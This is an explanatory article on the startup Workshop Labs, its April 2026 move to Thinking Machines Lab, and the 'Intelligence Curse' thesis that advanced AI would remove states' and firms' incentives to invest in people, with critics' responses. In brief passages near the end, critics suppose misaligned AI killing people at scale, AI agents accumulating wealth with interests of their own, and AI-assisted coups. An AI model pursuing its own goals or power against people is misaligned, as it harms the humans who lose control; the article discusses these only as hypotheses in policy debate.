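# Workshop Labs and "The Intelligence Curse"

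## What was Workshop Labs, and what happened to it?

Workshop Labs was an AI startup that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine founded in 2025. It built private AI models, each fitted to one person's knowledge and way of working. It stopped being independent in April 2026, when it joined Thinking Machines Lab, a much larger AI company led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

Workshop Labs grew out of "The Intelligence Curse", an April 2025 essay series in which Drago and Laine warned that once AI can do nearly all paid work, governments and companies will lose their reasons to invest in people. The company was their attempt to counteract this.

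Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many competing definitions. Drago and Laine use OpenAI's definition, which is AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet this definition without being conscious or resembling a human mind, so long as employers did better by using it than by hiring people.

Training a large AI model from scratch costs far more than most young startups can raise. A company in Workshop Labs' position can instead start with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output) anyone may download and run. The company can then post-train the model, which means training it further on new data to change its knowledge or behaviour, using the customer's own material. Whenever the customer asks for something, the company runs the trained model to produce an answer,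 which is called inference. The customer's emails and notes pass through someone else's computers during both post-training and inference, so a company that promises privacy has to engineer its systems to protect them.

### From two essays to a company

Laine had a background in language model research, and Drago in AI policy. *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024), on which Laine was lead author, is a benchmark of more than 13,000 questions that test whether a model can identify facts about itself and its circumstances, such as whether a prompt comes from a real user or a test. Laine and Drago each published his own essay on the economics of AGI before they wrote together.

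Laine's essay appeared first, in late December 2024, under his pen name L Rudolf L. He called it "Capital, AGI, and human ambition", and posted it on the discussion forum LessWrong as "By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI". He argued that rich people who want something done now usually have to find talented people and win them over, which gives talented people who start with nothing a way to rise. AI that replaces labour would let the rich buy the result directly, and Laine expected those who were already rich when that happened to stay on top.

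Drago followed in January 2025 with "The Intelligence Curse", which gave the later series its title. He considered the same change from the state's perspective, using the example of countries that live on oil revenue and neglect their citizens. In April 2025, Drago and Laine combined the two lines of thought in a series with its own website. They added a forecast of how companies would shed staff and a plan for preventing the outcome.

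The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, later interviewed Drago for its podcast, and another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, rebroadcast the interview as *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*. Drago summarized the thesis by saying that once humans are no longer the dominant source of production, "Your incentives aren't to invest in your people." He said most companies would take the chance to halve their wage bill while getting better and faster results, and he did not attribute this to malice. That view partly explains why he and Laine started a business instead of staying with essays and advocacy. If incentives cause the problem, pleading with employers will not do much, but a product that people want to pay for might help.

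The show's host, Nathan Labenz, divided Drago's advice into steps for society, individuals and companies. Society should invest in open-source AI, so that the owners of a few models cannot charge everyone else for access to intelligence. Individuals should guard their know-how and look for careers that nobody else has. Companies should design AI that strengthens the individual user and leaves the user in control of economically valuable data. Workshop Labs was Drago and Laine's attempt to follow the advice for companies. Its product was not yet public when Labenz introduced the episode, and he hoped to have the team back when it launched "in the coming months".

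### "AI that makes you irreplaceable"

Drago and Laine said their mission was to make people irreplaceable. On a copy of its website, Workshop Labs appealed to customers with the slogan "AI that makes you irreplaceable" and, referring to the essays, warned that "The intelligence curse threatens to make human expertise worthless". In a recruitment notice on the same page, it invited engineers to help create AI that "augments rather than replaces". Its product Garden learned from a user's emails, documents and calendar.

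"Irreplaceable" is a strong word for a personal assistant, and it makes sense only in light of the essays. Experienced employees are valuable partly because they have knowledge that exists nowhere else, such as which client needs careful handling, why the last project failed, and what a good draft looks like. In the interview, Drago described AI moving up a company's ranks as the company captures more of that knowledge. By this reasoning, an employee who controlled a model trained on the same knowledge would still have something to bargain with. That depends on who ends up holding the data, and an employer has its own copy of most work email.

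Besides the founders, the team included Addie Foote and Tim Kostolansky. In March 2026 both went on the programmers' forum Hacker News to present code the company had written for post-training Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Foote, posting as addiefoote8, said the team had built its own tools because the existing ones from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, would have been messy to use on a model of that size. In the same thread, Kostolansky complained about the poor state of open software for big models and argued that a model is not "truly open" if almost nobody has the means to retrain it.

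Drago said the team hoped to release the code within one to two weeks, after a safety check. Workshop Labs wanted to know whether much faster training code that could run on fairly small sets of processors would give more people access to dangerous biological capabilities. Drago expected that it would not. Still, a programme that relies on spreading AI widely faces a difficulty, because tools that let a nurse or a translator shape a powerful model are also available to people who want to train away its safeguards.

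It is unclear whether Drago and Laine incorporated Workshop Labs as a public benefit corporation, the American legal form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. This has some bearing on the mission because a purpose written into a company's charter, unlike a slogan on a website, gives directors legal cover for turning down profitable work that conflicts with it.

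### Funding

Workshop Labs belonged to the first batch of Seldon Lab, a San Francisco accelerator for companies working on AI safety and security. (An accelerator coaches a group of young companies for a few months and presents them to investors.) The only funding figure found covers the whole batch. When Seldon Lab advertised the demo day for its second batch, in April 2026, it said the first had "raised $10M+" and had sold to Anthropic and xAI. It named two companies from the first batch, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, and Lucid Computing, which works on verifying where AI chips are. The batch total is a poor guide to what Workshop Labs raised, since one or two companies may account for most of the money.

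Workshop Labs differed somewhat from the other companies in Seldon's second batch, which worked on cyber defence for critical infrastructure, methods for controlling AI systems and cheaper ways of observing what those systems do. Those companies were guarding against AI that misbehaves or that attackers get hold of. Drago and Laine worried about AI that does exactly what its owners ask, so an AI safety investor who backed Workshop Labs had to accept economic power as one of the dangers. Labenz, who by his own account worries more about losing control of AI altogether, said the interview had forced him to consider that things could go badly wrong even if researchers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

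### The move to Thinking Machines Lab

Soumith Chintala, chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab and a co-founder of the machine-learning library PyTorch, announced the move on X. Blockchain.News' *Thinking Machines acquires Workshop Labs* (2026) dates his post to 13 April. The article is of little use beyond the date, because it confuses Murati's lab with an older data analytics firm of a similar name and cites a 2024 "impact report" by Workshop Labs, which did not exist until 2025.

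The word "acquires" in its headline is therefore not enough to establish what changed hands. When a small AI company "joins" a large one, the buyer may have bought the whole business, hired the staff and left an empty company behind, or hired the staff and licensed the technology. The difference matters to customers because it determines who takes over any personal data and whether the old privacy promises still bind anyone. Neither the structure of the deal nor a price has become public.

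The buyer, Thinking Machines Lab, was much larger than Workshop Labs. According to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, Murati and other former OpenAI staff raised $2 billion in the lab's first five months. By the spring of 2026 it had about 120 employees, and in March it made a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia for a gigawatt of computing capacity, roughly the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor. Its first product was Tinker, a service that lets developers post-train models without managing the many linked machines the job requires.

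Workshop Labs had previously had access to Tinker and had recently become something of a rival to it. In the Hacker News thread a month before the deal, Foote had written that the company's own code cost less per token than anything on the market, "including training APIs like Tinker". (Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The team made this comparison itself while promoting its work, but if it was roughly right, Thinking Machines had a clear commercial reason to want these engineers, apart from any sympathy with the essays.

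Much of Thinking Machines Lab's statement of purpose also resembles Drago and Laine's views. The lab says that AI systems "remain difficult for people to customize to their specific needs and values" and that knowledge of how to train them is concentrated in the top research labs. It promises to publish papers and code, and it wants to build systems that work with people instead of "focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems".

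However, the word "solely" commits the lab to little. The lab also says it is building models at the frontier of capability in science and programming, and by the essays' reasoning, more capable models would eventually make human workers dispensable. Customisation does not remove the problem, because its effect on workers depends on who does the customising. Built In describes Tinker's users as developers who adapt models to specific tasks or industries. An insurer could adapt a model to its claims department in order to run the department with fewer people. Workshop Labs had meant to give the tailored model to the person whose job was at stake. A general training service includes no such commitment, so it would have to come from the founders' influence on what the lab sells.

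They arrived while founding members of the lab were leaving. On 21 April, eight days after Chintala's post, The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta had now hired five of them, most recently the engineer Joshua Gross. Murati had earlier turned down a reported $1 billion offer for the company. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, reportedly received a package from Meta worth $1.5 billion over six years. Bidding wars for the few people who might build AGI are no evidence against Laine's prediction that people with money would stop needing talent, because the prediction concerns a world after AGI.

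No information has emerged about Drago and Laine's roles at Thinking Machines since April 2026, or about what happened to Garden after the move.

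## Why would advanced AI give states and firms less reason to invest in people?

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) builds the argument behind Workshop Labs in stages, from job cuts inside companies to government finances.

### How companies would empty out

Drago and Laine begin with a thought experiment set in 2030. A chief executive can buy an AI system that does any junior employee's tasks 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Years earlier the company bought everyone laptops, but a laptop was useless without an analyst to use it. The new system takes instructions in plain English, and a year's trial shows that keeping people involved makes the work slower and worse. If the chief executive keeps the junior staff anyway, the company will lose badly to competitors that fired theirs.

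Drago and Laine call the resulting process pyramid replacement, because a large office-based firm has many juniors at the bottom and few seniors at the top. Such a firm loses people every year to promotion, retirement and other employers, and refills the bottom layer with graduates. It can therefore shrink without firing anyone. Drago and Laine expect most firms to start this way, since early systems will have too many glitches to justify mass layoffs, while firms that do nothing will fall behind. They describe six stages:

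1. Firms hire fewer entry-level staff.
2. Entry-level hiring stops, and hiring one level up shrinks fast.
3. Firms lay off the remaining entry-level staff, often when a recession or a bad quarter gives them an excuse, and the cuts begin to reach management.
4. AI does almost every job in the company.
5. Only the top executives remain, directing a large number of AI agents.
6. In some firms the board replaces the executives too.

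*The Intelligence Curse* describes the sixth stage as its most speculative, and says that taste, long-range planning and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead of AI for years. Regulation, unions, high prices, sceptical managers or weak competition could slow the earlier stages. Jobs at the same level would also disappear at different times. Software engineers are exposed early, while senior people in industries that depend on prestige or personal relationships may last much longer. In *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, Drago expected the first effects in office-based firms with more than 500 employees, because small businesses define jobs less clearly and robots lag behind software.

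Competition drives this process, but it pushes firms to replace people only once AI works better alone than with a person. Until then, it favours firms that combine the two. Much of Drago and Laine's remedy is meant to prolong this earlier period.

### What would happen to wages

Earlier waves of automation destroyed jobs but created better-paid ones. Drago and Laine doubt that advanced AI would do the same, and cite a model by two economists as showing that "by default, wages plummet".

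In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break all human work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computing a machine needs to do each one. A threshold that rises over time separates the tasks machines can do from those that still require a person. Below the threshold, the amount of a task that gets done is k + l, where k is capital (machines) and l is labour, so either can do the task. Above it, the amount is just l. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

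When machines are plentiful and many tasks still require people, labour is scarce and wages are high. If automation gets too far ahead of the supply of machines, labour stops being scarce. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra unit of capital, and wages drop sharply even though some tasks still require a person. Building more machines can make labour scarce again and raise wages. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

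The outcome depends heavily on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh simulate this over 20 years and over five, with the economy growing about ten times faster than usual in the meantime. If there is no limit and enough very complex tasks remain, wages can rise forever, as they do in the "business-as-usual" simulation. In another simulation, wages collapse after a burst of automation and later recover. "By default" is Drago and Laine's interpretation, since Korinek and Suh get a permanent collapse by assuming that machines can eventually do everything. But Drago and Laine are asking what happens after AGI, so the full-automation scenarios are the relevant ones.

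Their other source, Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), uses a simpler formula. Output is Y = A·L^a·K^b, where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital, and a and b are positive and sum to at most 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output, which is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. Since a is below 1, the wage falls as L rises. If a is 0.6, a value chosen here for illustration, a tenfold increase in L with A and K unchanged cuts the wage by about 60%. AI that can do any job has the same effect as adding an enormous number of workers.

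However, AI would also help build capital and improve technology, so Barnett thinks wages could hold steady or rise for many years. He is more pessimistic about the long run, when innovation nears its physical limits while land and energy remain scarce. People need a wage that at least buys food, but AI may be able to work for less. He guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a related result, in which wages settle at the value of the computing resources needed to do the same work. How low that is depends on how much computing a job takes and what else the computers could be doing.

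Barnett stresses that he is forecasting wages, not welfare, since people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. In a later essay, *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to end up much better off even as wages collapse. Drago and Laine would ask who would make the payments and what would stop the payers from changing their minds.

### Why money would stop needing talent

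In the chapter on capital in *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine explain why rich people have trouble buying exceptional work, the problem that Laine's first essay started from. It is hard to recognise talent in a field without having some yourself, so investors miss good people or rely on credentials, which few people have. Many of the best people also care more about a discipline or a mission than about pay. This is why investors with billions compete to back a few founders.

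If AI could do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people, capital would become a general substitute for labour. Once one AI system can do the work of a star researcher, anyone who can afford the chips can run a copy. The copies would compete on price, and none would turn down dull work to pursue its own vision. A venture capital fund could finance hundreds of AI-run startups without looking for founders.

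Drago and Laine then consider how ambitious people rise today. They expect entrepreneurship to become easier at first, because AI helps small teams, but uncertain later. Human achievement in the hard sciences might end within a few years, because AI improves quickly wherever there is a clear test of success. Thinkers such as Keynes and Rawls had influence partly because genius is rare, and a flood of ideas from AI would end that rarity. Politics might be the route that changes least, since voters probably want human politicians and politicians make the rules.

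If these routes close, only redistribution could dislodge the people who are already rich. Drago and Laine find little comfort in history, citing *The Great Leveler*, which attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Their best case resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but status depends on what one's family did before AGI (their example is having an uncle who worked at OpenAI). In a worse case, a few AI trillionaires hold almost unchecked power, and in the worst case humanity goes extinct.

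### Why governments would follow the money

Drago and Laine use "powerful actors" to mean states, corporations and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape how people live. They think such actors look after people because people yield a return, usually through taxes or profits, and because people can threaten an actor's hold on power through votes or revolt. A government that taxes work gains from good schools, roads and courts because these make its citizens more productive. A Silicon Valley company does its programmers' laundry because they might otherwise leave for a competitor.

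Drago and Laine look at rentier states to see what happens when the return on investing in people disappears. These states get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work. Many seem to suffer from the resource curse, a disputed tendency for resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and serve their citizens worse than more diversified ones. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Congo has also suffered long wars and authoritarian rule, so its poverty is weak evidence about the effect of incentives.

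The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog offer a better comparison, which Drago and Laine quote at length. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. From 1995 to 2014, both had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 a head. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

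Oil money does not force a ruler to neglect the population. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, and will otherwise keep as much of the money as they can. Such rulers spend on welfare when they have reason to fear a revolt, as in Oman and most of the other Gulf monarchies. This fits Drago and Laine's account well, since how citizens live depends on how much of a threat they are when the ruler gets no return from them.

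Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken that protection too. A government with advanced AI could spot nearly every serious threat to its rule and put down an uprising with autonomous drones instead of soldiers who might refuse to fight. They therefore expect autocracies to succumb to the curse and think democracy is probably necessary to escape it.

The state's return on educating people can disappear while they still have jobs. Suppose, in an example that is not from the essays, that schooling one child costs the state $100,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the state collects an extra $150,000, for a net gain of $50,000. If AI cuts the rise in earnings to $100,000, the state collects only $30,000 and loses $70,000. A state that cared only about money and power would then pay for schooling only if citizens had the political power to insist on it.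 The state loses money whenever schooling adds less than about $333,000 to earnings, so the financial case for schools can fail while educated workers are still valuable.

Drago and Laine use similar reasoning against the claim that some jobs are safe because people will always want a human to do them. Parents may well want human teachers, but the state will no longer have a financial reason to fund the school, and parents without wages cannot pay for it.

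"The Intelligence Curse" predicts that governments will live on taxes from AI companies and from the firms that supply them with land, energy and chips. AI companies would become rentiers, collecting a fee on nearly all economic activity. Ordinary people would have little to spend, so they would also lose their influence as customers, and production would shift towards what states and the very rich want, such as territory, luxury or a colony on Mars.

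Drago and Laine suggest watching the sources of state revenue for signs that the curse is taking hold. They put corporate taxes at 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022 (Tax Foundation's *OECD Tax Revenue by Country 2024* has 11.8%). Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in Congo. The warning sign would be other countries starting to rely on AI companies for revenue as these countries rely on oil and mining. But Norway and Congo have similar shares and treat their people very differently. The measure can show that a state depends less on its people's work, but not that it has begun to neglect them.

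Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil for several reasons. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, whereas AI and robots could eventually do all of this work. Oil states also have a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them, because oil runs out or the world stops relying on it, while AI does not run out and keeps improving. States compete with each other, so a country that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind one that lets its companies reinvest the money.

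### How far incentives decide the outcome

Drago and Laine concede that culture and institutions also shape societies, and that an incentive does not guarantee a result. In *The Intelligence Curse* they argue that incentives tend to prevail in the long run, because states that organise themselves uncompetitively lose out to others. One of their examples is the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield, and power was centralised. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and as mass infantry replaced chariots, power spread and inequality fell. On this view, liberal democracy has flourished partly because industrial economies reward educated and free populations, and a new technology could end that.

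"The Intelligence Curse" also responds to people who expect AI to free humanity from such pressures. It says great abundance would reduce the harm, but warns against trusting any arrangement that leaves most people without power. A single benevolent ruler with superintelligent AI could become corrupt, and nobody could do anything about it. AI might eventually help humanity coordinate to escape harmful competition, but the paper predicts that AI will replace workers first.

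### How Drago and Laine would break the curse

Drago and Laine also take some hope from the bronze and iron example, because if technology shapes incentives, people can change those incentives by choosing what to build. They also draw on countries that have escaped the resource curse. Norway did so through good government. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen, and the country has one of the highest standards of living in the world. But Norway had a stable democracy, working courts and an honest civil service before it found oil. Few countries have all of these, and building them takes a long time. AI could also erode institutions while reformers are trying to improve them. For these reasons, Drago and Laine do not rely on good government alone.

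The other way out is to diversify the economy so that the state has to rely on its people again. Saudi Arabia is trying this as the world nears peak oil production. Since AI gives states no such reason to diversify, Drago and Laine want to build technology that keeps people valuable. Their plan has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratize.

**Avert.** Putting powerful AI in everyone's hands also puts it in the hands of terrorists, and Drago and Laine expect governments to respond to an AI-assisted catastrophe by centralising control of the technology. That would hand one actor most of the economy. They therefore oppose a global authority with the power to block AI training, and also a single government-run AGI project. They would rather make the world harder to attack, which would remove the security argument for centralising. *The Intelligence Curse* includes a long list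 of measures:

- Against pandemics, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, checking who buys dangerous biological materials, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and killing germs in indoor air with ultraviolet light.
- Against hacking, they suggest using AI to rewrite old and insecure software, and to prove mathematically that important code does what it should.
- Against AI systems that pursue goals of their own, they support research on alignment and on control, which means limiting the damage a misaligned system can do.

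They want governments to pay for much of this through crash programmes like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

**Diffuse.** In the short term, Drago and Laine want AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. As long as a person with AI does better work than AI alone, firms and states profit from investing in people, and nobody has to order them to. The proposals include:

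- better interfaces, augmented reality and non-invasive brain-computer links, so that people can direct AI quickly enough to remain useful;
- easy ways for individuals and small businesses to post-train models on their own knowledge and judgement, which is close to what Workshop Labs later tried to sell;
- tools that let people own their data and keep it away from the big AI companies, so that they have something to bargain with;
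- affordable computing and cheap open-weight models. If an AI worker costs $20,000 a year, a company can use it to replace an employee, but few employees can afford one of their own.

In April 2025, "The Intelligence Curse" said there were at least a few years to do this, partly because AI was still poor at long projects that depend on unwritten context. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so there may be less time than that.

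Drago and Laine accept that augmentation will not work forever and that it could increase inequality by helping the most talented people most. It is meant to give many people time to acquire a stake in the AI economy. In the longer term, they imagine that everyone has AI agents aligned in detail to their own values and judgement. The agents would earn money for their owners, and the state would tax that income, giving it a financial reason once again to want its citizens to do well. This works only if an agent that draws on one person's taste and unwritten knowledge earns more than a generic agent, because otherwise customers have no reason to pay that person. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, so that people remain the owners.

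As people's work becomes less valuable, they have to rely more on political power to protect them, so "The Intelligence Curse" proposes strengthening democracy. Some of its proposals use AI, which could interview citizens on a large scale and explain their views to politicians, or track which companies lobbied for a bill and what they changed. AI could also audit confidential records without leaking them, so governments could prove they are keeping their promises. Other proposals are familiar reforms, such as tighter rules on campaign finance and corruption, a more competent civil service, and courts and legislatures fast enough to check a government that uses AI.

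Drago and Laine also want governments to prepare in case many people can no longer earn a living. A public fund could own shares in highly automated companies and pay part of the profits to every citizen, or a constitution could oblige the state to meet basic needs. Either would give people an income that does not depend on their usefulness to an employer, which they could spend or use to start businesses. Drago and Laine want these plans ready in advance, since citizens have more leverage while the economy still depends on their work.

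## Do the critics and the evidence so far bear the argument out?

On 30 May 2025, a month after the series appeared, Drago and Laine condensed it into an op-ed for TIME, *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* (2025). They opened with a remark made two days earlier by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. They warned that a basic income might never come, and argued that people who owned some AI would have more power than people waiting for a payment.

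BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, included the essays in its readings, and the Limitless Podcast discussed them for an hour and a half. Academic writers have mostly summarized them briefly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for example, covers them in a section on unemployment and concentrated wealth. The blog post *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* also warns of the danger but recommends citizens' assemblies chosen by lot.

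Bloggers and forum users wrote much of the detailed criticism. Some of it predates the series and responds to Laine's first essay on capital. Laine later complained that readers had argued about whether to save money before AGI, when his subject was power.

### Whether voters would share out the income

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Laine in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He thinks it "pretty likely" that governments will step in. They could require AI systems to obey the state over the company that built them, or rival AI companies could keep each other from overthrowing the government. Elections would then still matter. Voters tolerate great fortunes today partly because growth depends on capitalism, and Alexander expects them to be less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats". A tax on these fortunes could work slowly. If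 it held the return on capital one percentage point below the economy's growth rate, a fortune's size relative to the economy would halve in about 70 years.

*Let them eat Nvidia chips* (2026) similarly argues that owners could abandon everyone else only if the change came overnight, because a slower change would force redistribution along the way.

Drago and Laine worry that it could come nearly that fast. A society might notice full automation coming and go through it within one election cycle. They point to Russia in the 1990s, where a few oligarchs took over the country's resources during a rapid economic transition. They also doubt that the money for a generous basic income will arrive in time. Governments are already deep in debt, and the explosive growth that could fund it probably won't come before general-purpose robots do.

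In the baseline of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the income that AI's owners collect settles near an eighth of total output. It approaches half if their pricing power rises with automation and AI firms also capture a growing share of production. In one British case, the state raises about 5.2% of output, and a public fund recovers to more than three times annual output. British taxes now come to roughly 35% of output, so 5.2% would not replace the taxes on wages. The fund could raise more, because at a 4% return it would earn 12% of output every year.

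All of this helps only people who live in a country with AI income to tax. Drago and Laine point out that states would struggle to extend a basic income to non-citizens, and that immigration would probably get harder once foreign workers brought no economic benefit. They expect something like a global caste system based on country of birth. Alexander's voters have no obvious reason to prevent that, since the people who lose most cannot vote in the countries that gain.

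### The dispute over the resource curse

When Drago and Laine posted the series on LessWrong, one commenter rejected "the standard story of the resource curse" and said Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show anything. Drago and Laine replied with more literature, including a 1997 book by the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl. The book has nearly 5,000 citations, but that only shows that its explanation is popular, which the commenter had not denied.

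Political scientists have tested the idea on larger samples. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He estimated that oil lowered the score of a country as dependent on it as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with other differences between countries like Kuwait and Denmark. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they instead followed 168 countries over time, with some records going back to 1800, and looked at whether each became less democratic as it came to rely on oil or minerals. They found no such effect in the long run, and some signs of the opposite.

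Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed those data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They found that oil did hold back democracy from about 1980, after governments in oil-producing countries took control of revenue that foreign companies used to keep.

If Andersen and Ross are right, much depends on who collects the income from AI. It goes first to private companies, most of them American or Chinese. A government that fails to tax these companies does not become a rentier state, though its people may be no better off as a result. Heavy taxes would give a government the money to support its citizens, but would also make it independent of them, which is what Drago and Laine fear.

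One of Drago and Laine's sources gives the critics some support. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. The United States and most of Europe are already fairly democratic as AI arrives. The case that AI will make them less so therefore has to rest on the ways it differs from oil, above all its potential to replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation every government needs, and historical data cannot settle whether those differences will be enough.

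People who borrow the comparison sometimes overstate it. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing AI use before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. It says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty", which is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman.

### Whether people would stay useful

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that people will run out of valuable things to do. He was responding to "Capital in the 22nd Century", an essay by Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell that also assumes AI will replace all human labour. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Thompson pointed to farming, which once employed most people. Machines took over the work, and people found new jobs that others would pay for.

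However, AGI as Drago and Laine define it could do most of those new jobs as soon as they appeared, which a tractor could not. Thompson's precedent is therefore a better argument against expecting AGI soon than against Drago and Laine's account of what would follow it. Some people will still pay for a human performer or priest, but they will need an income to do so.

Bottlenecks are a more serious objection, and Drago and Laine accept much of it. They expect vague tasks that depend on context to be automated last. In April 2025 they cited work by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. On the trend then, AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks with 80% reliability, and almost nine from completing year-long ones. They expected breakthroughs to shorten these timelines. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual simulation, the bottlenecks never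 end.

Drago and Laine add that states would still have a reason to invest in people even if only a small fraction remained economically useful, because nobody knows in advance which children will be in that fraction. This would protect spending on schools more than spending on pensions.

### Whether the owners would keep control

Laine expected people who were rich before AGI to keep their advantage. Alexander's first two reasons for doubt were that AI might kill everyone, and that it might change the world so much that property becomes meaningless. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* quotes Thompson, who found it "odd" that AI would become so capable and yet remain under human control and present-day property law.

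Beren Millidge made a version of this objection in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* in May 2024, before Laine's essay. He compares humans living off an AI economy to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries peacefully. The best returns moved from land to factories and railways, and much of the growth went to new firms that needed little outside money. Landlords could not charge a factory owner the full value of a site, because only the factory owner knew what it was worth.

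Millidge thinks independent AI agents would accumulate wealth of their own in the same way. Any wealth that goes to newcomers compounds. If the original owners' share of the economy shrinks by 1% each round of growth, it halves after about 69 rounds. If it shrinks by half each round, it falls below 1% after seven, and Millidge thinks incumbents today probably keep less than half. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. He still expects most people to live better than they do now for a long time, and human political power to outlast human economic power.

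The debate over capital prompted Millidge to repost the essay on LessWrong, where commenters disputed the history. One noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another replied that these are the few families that kept their position. A different commenter made the more important point that Millidge's leaks depend on AI agents having interests of their own. If humans solved alignment, the commenter argued, the situation would resemble an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats' share of workers and industrialists was devoted to enriching the aristocrats.

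Millidge's argument is a serious problem for Laine's forecast of a permanent ruling class. It also makes the outlook worse for everyone else, because even widely distributed AI shares could shrink to a tiny part of the economy. Drago and Laine's proposed ban on AI systems owning assets would block the most direct way for that to happen, but it would not stop the people who run AI companies from outmanoeuvring small shareholders who understand little of what those companies do.

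Another LessWrong commenter said Drago and Laine seemed to assume that AI progress would stop after AI could do every job but before it became dangerous. The commenter argued that an economy with no human workers would include automated weapons factories and biology labs, so AI able to run it could already kill people on a large scale. Drago and Laine denied assuming that progress would stop there, and said the jobs would not come back as AI grew smarter. They conceded that job losses will not matter if misaligned superintelligence kills everyone in 2027, but thought it would be foolish for nobody to prepare for the cases in which that does not happen.

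A third critic thought AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying were more likely to end human control than slow economic pressure. Drago and Laine answered that economic pressure works faster when technology changes quickly, that it can reshape states suddenly in a crisis, and that leaders who see it coming will act early. They also argued that coups get easier once a country does not need its workers. The critic replied that fast change and crises speed up coups at least as much. That reply seems right about which danger to tackle first, because someone planning a coup with AI-controlled weapons does not have to wait for the public to lose its jobs.

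### How "Gradual Disempowerment" differs

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and Drago and Laine cite it. Both works argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people, and that AI could end this even if every system did what its operator asked.

Kulveit and colleagues give culture equal weight with the economy and the state. AI could produce most of the stories, arguments and companionship that shape what people want, and ideas that spread well among machines might be bad for humans. They also describe how losses in one area cause losses in another, as when companies that have automated their work use the profits to influence law. On their account, nobody has to end up in charge, because executives and ministers could also lose their influence as they hand over decisions to keep up with competitors.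 Drago and Laine acknowledged on LessWrong that their series mentions culture and propaganda only in passing, and referred readers to Kulveit and colleagues for both.

The essays contribute a forecast of the order in which firms will cut staff, an account of how ambitious people would lose their routes to success, and a plan for keeping people economically useful. In their version, powerful humans probably stay in control, at least for a while. This difference affects the remedy. Personal AI agents might protect citizens from a selfish government or employer, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, millions of competing agents could also lead everyone to stop making decisions sooner.

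### The danger of spreading AI widely

Drago and Laine's plan to spread AI widely would also arm some dangerous people. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if technology ever let ordinary individuals cause mass destruction, preventing it might take extreme surveillance. He imagined everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones that AI monitored around the clock. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed a global body that could stop the training of any model above one billion parameters, a limit that the largest version of GPT-2 exceeded in 2019.

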